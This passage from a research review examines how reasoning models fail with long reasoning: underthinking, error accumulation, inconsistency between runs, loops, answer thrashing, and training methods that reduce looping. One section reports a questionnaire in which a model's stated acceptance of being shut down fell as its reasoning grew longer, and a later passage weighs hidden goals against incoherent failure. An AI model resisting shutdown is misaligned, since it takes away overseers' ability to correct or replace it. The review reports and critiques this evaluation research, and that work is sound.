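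| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

In the condition that can show causation, longer reasoning helped as often as it hurt, even though the team had designed most of the tasks to make it hurt. Harm is therefore not a general property of long reasoning, but it does occur in some models, especially the three Claude models, which did worse on both counting tasks.

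### A questionnaire about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 multiple-choice questionnaires on behavior relevant to AI safety. One includes a question about how the model feels about being unplugged in favor of a better assistant, with the answers "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that." The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71%.

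The change in Sonnet 4's answers warrants some caution because the researchers singled out this questionnaire for its clear trends, and most results on the other fourteen were flat or noisy. Choosing between two sentences is also very different from resisting a shutdown, and Sonnet 4's longer traces often included doubts about whether the preference they described was real. Still, the result shows that a safety test can give different answers with short reasoning than with long reasoning.

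### Switching approaches too often

A model can also drift from one approach to another without finishing any of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, even though the traces are long. They split traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, into "thoughts" that each pursue one approach, using words such as "alternatively" to find the breaks. Traces with wrong answers used 225% more tokens and switched approach 418% more often than traces with right answers. However, these figures pool different questions, and the models switched more on harder ones, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

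To find out whether the models had abandoned good ideas, Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each thought could lead to the correct answer. They scored underthinking over N wrong answers as

$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i - \hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

where Tᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, the answer contributes zero. In one example, a correct thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, for a score of 0.946.

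More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one thought that the judges accepted. But in a test of their accuracy, the judges also accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If these errors were independent, an answer with six incorrect thoughts would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accepted, and the example above had 25 thoughts. The share of wrong answers that contain an abandoned good idea could therefore be much lower than 70%.

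A better test is to reduce switching and see whether accuracy improves. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of tokens that signal a switch during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of a switch by about 20, so a 20% chance becomes roughly 1.2%.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching tokens, normal | Switching tokens, with penalty |
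|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, but the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching. DeepSeek-R1 switched less than half as often, yet its accuracy rose only one point. This suggests that frequent switching is mostly a symptom of being stuck. Prompting R1 to complete every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

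Some switches are valuable, such as the turn to number fields in the trace that disproved Erdős's conjecture. *SmartSwitch* (2025) identifies hasty switching, rather than switching itself, as the problem. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models on pairs of continuations at the points where they switch, so that they learn to persist with promising approaches but can still leave poor ones.

### More effort in models of 2026

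*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on other tasks at different effort settings. With more effort, the models usually solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved with less. However, GPT-5.6-sol solved fewer tasks overall at the extra-high setting than at high, 73 of 89 terminal tasks compared with 76. Each task ran only once per setting, and a check with four runs found such reversals about as often as expected by chance.

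Larger differences appear in tasks with images. On *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from pictures, going from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. More effort generally helped on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), but GPT-6 Astra lost 14 points in one category between high and extra-high effort. Models also still have trouble recognizing questions that have no determinate answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), instructions to reason longer lowered the share of these questions that models recognized from 77.1% to 62.1%, but barely affected ordinary questions.

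The strongest opposite result comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), which had models measure a material's thermal properties by fitting a simulator to experimental data. Sometimes the simulator left out real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample, and a nearly perfect fit gave the wrong values. At its default effort, Claude Opus 5.5 often reported those values with confidence. At maximum effort, it used many times more reasoning and its score improved more than tenfold, while older and open-weight models gained nothing from the extra effort. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 already did well at their default settings, by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. Extra effort thus helped Opus 5.5 overcome a misleading pattern in a task where, unlike in the counting task, it could run new experiments and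 check its assumptions against the results.

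## Accumulating errors and answers that vary between runs

The more steps a model takes, the more chances it has to make a mistake. In the simplest account of how mistakes add up, every step is correct with the same probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and the model never repairs an error. The chance that t steps are all correct is then pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance is about 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100.

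The same account gives the number of steps, H, that a model can complete without error at a success rate s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this calculation to argue that a gain too small to notice on short tasks can make much longer tasks possible. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

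Real models sometimes notice and repair errors, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out that an error can make further errors more likely.

### Whether errors cause more errors

Errors tend to follow other errors. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of how models track a changing state, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. This is only a correlation, and differences in difficulty could explain it.

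Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of steps on 80% of problems and in 12% of steps on the rest, and that errors don't affect later steps. The error rate would still be about 9% after an error and 3% after a correct step, because steps that follow an error are more likely to come from the harder problems. Clustering of this kind also leaves more traces free of errors. Here, 29% of 100-step traces would contain none, compared with 4% if every step had the average error rate of 3.2%.

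To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to change the history and keep the task the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again.

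The team first had seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models answer without any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

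Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, either because the history grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with a correct history but also got worse as the mistakes increased.

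This is good evidence of causation because the team chose the errors itself. A likely explanation is that models learn to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and a wrong answer is more probable after many wrong answers.

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number each record, with reasoning off. Without intervention, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's output by ten, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When Serval put the true count before each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

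### Reasoning and prompted checks

With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the history left out their earlier reasoning traces. The traces did not refer to earlier answers.

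The result applies to mistakes in earlier turns. The experiment didn't test mistakes made earlier in the same long trace, which stay in the text the model is working from. Gemma3 models, which reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to, kept their earlier traces in the history and still showed self-conditioning. They differ from the Qwen3 models in both training and history, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

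The team also tried telling models to recheck the previous total before each new turn. Gemma3 did better at first, but the checks used up its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 with reasoning on gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking, though it had no self-conditioning left to cure. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. That suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs, but not tasks that depend on older information. (Training models to check themselves is a different approach.)

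Without reasoning, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 could add many more with at least 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They looked for repeated mistakes, which can also have other causes.

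### Recovering from an altered trace

A more direct test for long traces is to insert an error and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this with nine open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, altered it in one of seven ways, and had the same model continue it eight times. A trace counted as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

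Most models recovered from altered reasoning nearly every time, though less often when the alteration came early. The two strongest models still solved more than 99% of problems after five inserted errors with some reasoning between them. Recovery also depended on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of traces that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had begun, while the smaller model recovered in only 67.1% of traces that QwQ-32B had begun.

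The cost was extra length, which varied greatly between alterations.

| Alteration | Median change in trace length, nine models |
|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% |
| Wrong step | +16% |
| Random characters | +18% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +35% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Whole trace so far reworded | −37% |

The study's main figure, an increase in trace length of more than 200%, is an average for the Wikipedia paragraphs. Two models whose traces grew more than sevenfold raise that average. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote traces about five times as long after a correct step, so repairing errors can explain little of its extra text.

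Rewording harmed accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the meaning. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. This share rose after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences, but after rewording it fell to 8%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Their test of adding "Wait" after the alteration only partly supports this. On logic problems, adding "Wait" raised the share of robust traces by up to 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, but by less than one point after a wrong step, where there was little room for improvement.

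These results probably overstate how well models recover from their own errors. The tests used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and the inserted errors came from another model. A model may have more trouble catching its own errors, because it assigned them a fairly high probability when it generated them.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much worse recovery in an earlier paper, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They gave models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a complete wrong solution at the start of the trace, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy a great deal, but not to the level the models reached when solving the problem from scratch. The wrong solution included a final answer, and the models had no correct work of their own to return to. Larger models were also worse than smaller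 ones at recovering from short irrelevant openings.

Whether an error reaches the final answer may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on where the error falls. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors early in a chain of reasoning reached the final answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for late ones. But among late errors with three or four steps left, the share was 38.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 4.8% on grade-school word problems. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small model tested on competition mathematics often made its errors early, then built on them in steps that were consistent with one another.

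Short tests can hide the spread of errors, because an error in the last step has no later steps to affect. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that errors by Llama 3.3 70B seemed not to spread over four tool calls but did over six. A newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Because models sample their tokens, they can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency and how much from repeating the same wrong answer. They split error into two parts and define error-incoherence as the share due to variance:

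$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Squared bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. For a question with options A to D, each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, a run's error is the squared distance between its answer and (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

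Suppose a model answers A, the correct answer, in 60% of runs, B in 20% and C in 20%. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), so its squared bias is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24. Its average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The remaining 0.56 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.56/0.80, or 70%.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
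| A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| A 90%, B 5%, C 5% | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 92.5% |

The team measured how much of the error on a set of questions came from variance by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Most of the results use a similar measure based on logarithms, which shows the same trends. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on GPQA, a general knowledge test called MMLU, a set of real software bugs and several safety questionnaires, usually with 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer.

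### Long traces on the same question

Critics object that difficulty may explain this result, since models reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues also raise this problem and address it with a second comparison. For each GPQA question, they split the runs at the median length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence. On the software bugs, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

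Accuracy can stay the same while consistency changes. If short runs always get one question right and another wrong, while long runs get each right half the time, accuracy is 50% for both. If the wrong answer to each question is always the same, error-incoherence is 0% for the short runs and 50% for the long ones.

As in other comparisons where the model sets its own length, it may write more because it is already uncertain between answers. Critics have also suggested that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, in which case the effect would come from the question rather than the model.

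Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of whether length causes inconsistency. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra length itself made answers inconsistent, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. Budgets control length only loosely, but the result suggests that a long trace is more often a sign of inconsistency than its cause.

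Averaging several runs, known as ensembling, lowers error-incoherence much more reliably. If the runs are independent, it divides the variance by the number of runs and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 runs of o4-mini per question. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging four runs reduces variance from 0.56 to 0.14 and error-incoherence from 70% to 37%. Averaging can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, which may be why majority voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. It is also impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone.

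### A ratio that rises as errors fall

Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Between the last two rows of the table, error falls by three quarters and variance by two thirds, but error-incoherence rises from 70% to 92.5%. On a single question where all the wrong answers are the same, this measure of error-incoherence equals accuracy.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding about length, because on questions where models reasoned longer, total error was higher and variance grew faster than bias. The objection does apply to the findings about model size. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level, while their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. Where it rose, bias had fallen faster than variance, and the larger models' answers had not become more erratic. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship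 with size as inconsistent, and say that the measure concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of the fall on easy questions. The calculation assumes that every key is right, so when a key is wrong, it counts a model's consistently correct answers as pure bias. As a model gets better at easy questions, the ones with wrong keys make up more of its remaining error.

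The conclusion about AI safety is much less well supported. Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. But bias in these tests also includes errors caused by lack of ability. A model that misunderstands a chemistry question the same way every time has high bias without pursuing any goal. The method also needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals.

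### Several causes in one number

Critics also point out that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and weigh it badly. An experimenter could tell these apart by repeating the relevant facts just before the decision, or by letting the model request more information, and seeing which failures disappear. Hägele and colleagues ran neither test, but they did count how often Qwen3's traces contained "Wait", as a rough sign of self-correction. They found no clear relation between this count and error-incoherence on GPQA, and a positive one on MMLU.

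Serval is a small example of such a test because its ledger task scored several abilities separately at every step. Errors in recognizing a record from earlier in the ledger rose from about 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200, while the count stayed perfect. Putting irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on how well the model processed the current record. In a follow-up with the same irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the true number and in no runs with a reminder, so these failures came from losing track of a value and not from an inability to count.

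## Loops and oscillation between answers

A reasoning trace can also stop making progress without adding new errors. It may loop, repeating the same text or restating one argument in different words, or it may oscillate between two answers without settling on either.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe two traces by OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model distilled from QwQ-32B. In one, the problem pairs the letters A to L into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and asks for a probability. The model counted the pairings correctly, then kept rederiving in different phrasing that each pair is sorted, and finally repeated one such statement verbatim without end. In the other trace, the model repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started over.

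### Counting verbatim loops

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. All nine open reasoning models they tested on 60 AIME problems looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion.

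A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap suggests imperfect learning. Every model except Phi-4-reasoning also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest. The team ranked the problems by accuracy at temperature 0.8, where loops are rare, so looping had little influence on which problems counted as hard.

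The rule is strict and probably undercounts loops. It requires 20 repetitions, and the team capped responses at 30,000 tokens, so a cycle longer than about 1,500 tokens could never count. Neither could an argument repeated in different words. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded a case in which a command-line tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem, using increasingly exotic workarounds. A program that only matches text could miss most of those attempts.

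### When repeating is easier than progress

Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations for how imperfect learning leads to loops. In the first, the useful next step is hard to learn, so the model takes an easier step, such as restating a known fact, which leads back to the same place.

Suppose that at some point in its traces a teacher takes the easy step with probability p and a useful step with probability 1 − p. There are n possible useful steps, all equally common overall, and the problem determines which one is right. A student that can't tell which problem calls for which step has to use the same probabilities every time: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the useful ones. Learning to predict the teacher's traces means choosing these to maximize

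$$p \ln q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i, \qquad q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_n = 1$$

Raising any one probability slightly increases this quantity by the weight in front of its logarithm divided by the probability itself. At the maximum these ratios are all equal, since otherwise moving a little probability from one step to another would still help. Each probability therefore equals its weight:

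$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the right step a probability of 0.7, while the student gives each of the five useful steps 0.14 and the easy one 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher therefore always makes progress, while greedy decoding from the student always takes the easy step, returns to the same point and repeats. The loop occurs whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so confusing three useful steps is enough to cause it.

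To test the idea, the team trained small networks of about 85 million parameters to walk through a diagram. A start point leads to a hub, where five paths branch off, one of them to the goal. The only hard choice is at the hub. At every point, the training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the network often bounced between start and hub and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the team shortened the paths, which makes the right one easier to learn, accuracy was nearly perfect and loops almost disappeared. The training walks had the same chance of jumping back in both versions, so this is good evidence that difficulty caused the loops, at least in a very simple task.

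The evidence from real traces is more limited. The teacher, QwQ-32B, made substantial progress without looping when given the trace about two-letter words, cut just before its final loop. That fits the explanation, but it is one trace, and nobody can list all the possible steps in a real argument and measure their probabilities.

### Small errors that keep coming back

The trace about divisibility by 11 needs a different explanation, because the model moved forward each time but then made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this behavior in a second version of the walking task. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, with errors of around 0.05.

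Under greedy decoding, even a tiny preference decides which path the network takes. Its first choice at the hub was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, compared with 20% if its errors were unrelated from one visit to the next. With unrelated errors, it would eventually have tried every path. Instead, it took its most frequent path about 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases.

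Part of the persistence must come from what the network had learned, although having its earlier choice in the text might also have made the network repeat it. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chooses that path and so never puts it in the text.

Changing the training data removed these loops. When the training walks were slightly less likely to take paths they had already tried, the trained network never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always found the goal. Developers might similarly choose distillation traces in which the teacher tries something new after each failure, though the team tested this approach only on the diagram.

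### What temperature can and can't fix

Model providers commonly recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models to avoid loops. In the example with five useful steps, the chance of taking the easy step falls from 100% under greedy decoding to 90% at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. At a temperature of 1, the student escapes the loop but still has only a 14% chance of taking the right step. If every wrong choice brings it back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs one or two.

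The walking task shows the same drawback. The team allowed some wrong turns in the training walks so that the network could learn to try other paths. At temperature 1, the network's walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and it reached the goal within the limit in 72% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the perfect learner. At high temperatures, few of the OpenThinker3 models' responses looped, but they were still longer than the teacher's.

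Raising the temperature works much better against small persistent errors. In the task with five equally likely paths, it raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Whether a higher temperature only hides the cause depends on how badly the model has learned the step.

### How repetition sustains itself

Repeating a text makes further repetition more likely. Next-token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop but become more one-sided with each cycle. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, where earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Pipis and colleagues produced the effect by making one in 1,000 training walks an endless loop. With these walks included, the probability of jumping back to the start climbed toward 1 as a loop continued, while without them it stayed roughly constant.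 Ordinary training text also contains a few long repetitions, which may have the same effect on real models.

A long loop is therefore hard to leave even at high temperature. If each token in a 30-token cycle has a probability of 0.99, sampling at temperature 1 leaves the cycle in about 26% of repetitions, compared with 0.3% if each token has a probability of 0.9999.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for the cause of loops in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They found that most of the weight falls on the first few tokens of a text and on the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once a loop begins, the recent text consists of copies of the same passage, so most of the recent tokens that receive this weight make another copy more likely. This is a plausible explanation for why loops persist,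 but the measurements show only that attention and repetition rise together.

Duan and colleagues also found that a model starts repeating its reasoning before it repeats its wording. They sorted sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of the model's internal representations of them. Before a verbatim loop, the trace was already cycling through the same few groups in different wording. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent in this phase, and attention to them peaked. They conclude that the model is stuck and keeps retrying, and that the surge of attention drives the loop, but the surge could equally be a result of being stuck.

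### Numbers and sentences

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. It contains 700 tasks, such as calculating square roots to many digits and solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles, with instructions not to skip any step. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 44.9% |
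| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in models with and without reasoning training. A long decimal expansion may correctly contain a run of zeros, and once zeros fill the recent text, the model keeps writing them. Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, whose training traces contain many examples of backtracking and restating. The loop rates are high because the tasks were chosen to produce loops. On AIME 2025, none of these models looped on more than 10% of problems.

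Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in both Qwen families in the table, larger models fall into statement loops less often. The larger Qwen3 models also fall into numerical loops more often, so the total hardly changes with size.

The evidence on whether distillation makes models loop more is mixed. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had six times as many statement loops as QwQ-32B, which is the same size. But an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer version of R1 had fewer (6.3%) than Qwen3-8B.

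### Warning of a loop before it starts

If an argument starts circling before the words repeat, a program watching the model's internal state might detect the loop early. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell looping sentences from ordinary ones by their internal representations. It gives each new sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher the more the sentence resembles part of a loop. A running total then accumulates the evidence:

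$$S_i = \max\big(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r\big)$$

Here r is the average score in traces that don't loop. If r is −1, a sentence scoring 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total, and ten in a row bring the total to 15. A single such sentence has little effect because later sentences with below-average scores cancel it. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. This procedure, called CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), is a standard way to detect a change in a stream of measurements.

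Across eight models, the method caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, typically about 45 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces. Duan and colleagues call this a low rate, but about half the traces in their test sets looped. If 7 of every 100 traces looped, roughly the rate for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the method would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 22 normal traces. That is too many false alarms if each one ends the trace, but it may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts the model to try another approach.

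### Answer thrashing

Oscillation between two answers can have a different cause. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests of the model, Anthropic describes training traces that switched repeatedly between answers, which it calls answer thrashing. In one trace, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 cm², then wrote 48. The trace includes the sentence "I keep writing 48 by accident" and a later passage attributing the error to a demon. The final response derives 24 correctly but gives 48 as the answer.

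Correct working gives an area of 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, so training gave a higher reward for 48 and made it more probable. Anthropic traced the 48 in this transcript to an internal feature that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem statement. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced "the standard answer is 48" for the same part of the text. Both results suggest that the model had memorized the wrong answer, which then competed with its calculation.

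In the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that thrashing also occurs without a wrong answer key, over text such as variable names in code, and suggests that any memorized sequence may cause it. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic puts the frequency at around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% lower than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Anthropic saw no thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects it to be very rare outside training.

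Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 track a broader behavior called sustained uncertainty. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was prone to it during training. Mythos 5 was not, but it had more outbursts of frustration. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines sustained uncertainty as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. The rate exceeded 10% early in the later stages of training for Opus 4.8, but never exceeded 4% for Opus 5.

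These percentages are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% for thrashing, but the newer measure counts every repeated change of answer, whatever the cause, so the difference doesn't mean that thrashing became more common. In one example, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem with two defensible readings. Nothing in the transcript suggests a memorized answer, and more reasoning couldn't settle which reading was intended. A good response would give both readings and the answer to each, but a reward that checks for one final answer gives no credit for that.

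### Training against loops

Developers can also train models not to loop. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, has published loop rates for two attempts. Its *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January 2026, gives the rate for a 1.2-billion-parameter model after each stage of training.

| Stage | What the stage did | Loop rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Included reasoning traces in the training text | 15.74% |
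| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained the model to imitate synthetic reasoning traces | 14.98% |
| Preference training | Raised the probability of better responses relative to worse ones | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded correct answers and, early on, penalized repeated sequences | 0.36% |

Imitation hardly changed the rate of looping. For preference training, the company generated six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding. A judge model picked the best. For the rejected response, the company used one that looped, regardless of its score, or the lowest-scoring response if none looped. This stage removed 71% of the remaining loops, and reinforcement learning then removed 92% of those still left.

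Much of the large drop at the preference stage probably came from deliberately choosing looping responses as bad examples. The effect of the repetition penalty is harder to isolate, because the stage that used it also rewarded correct answers, which a trace stuck in a loop rarely reaches. But reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had received a small amount of it, looped about as often as the version without it.

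A more precise method, Antidoom, changes the model's choice only at the token where a loop begins. Liquid AI introduced it in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* in July 2026. The company runs the model on prompts likely to cause loops and looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. It marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected, then selects up to 20 other tokens that also had a high probability at that point. Training raises the probability of these alternatives and lowers that of the rejected token, while a penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

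On an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, Antidoom cut the loop rate on hard mathematics and programming prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B, it cut the rate under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%. For the first model, generating the training examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on one processor.

Loops began most often with the word "the" (11.4%), and much less often with "Wait" (2.6%). Banning words of hesitation would therefore miss most loops and remove some useful changes of direction. Liquid AI limits how often any one token appears among the rejected tokens, because too much suppression of common tokens harms reasoning.

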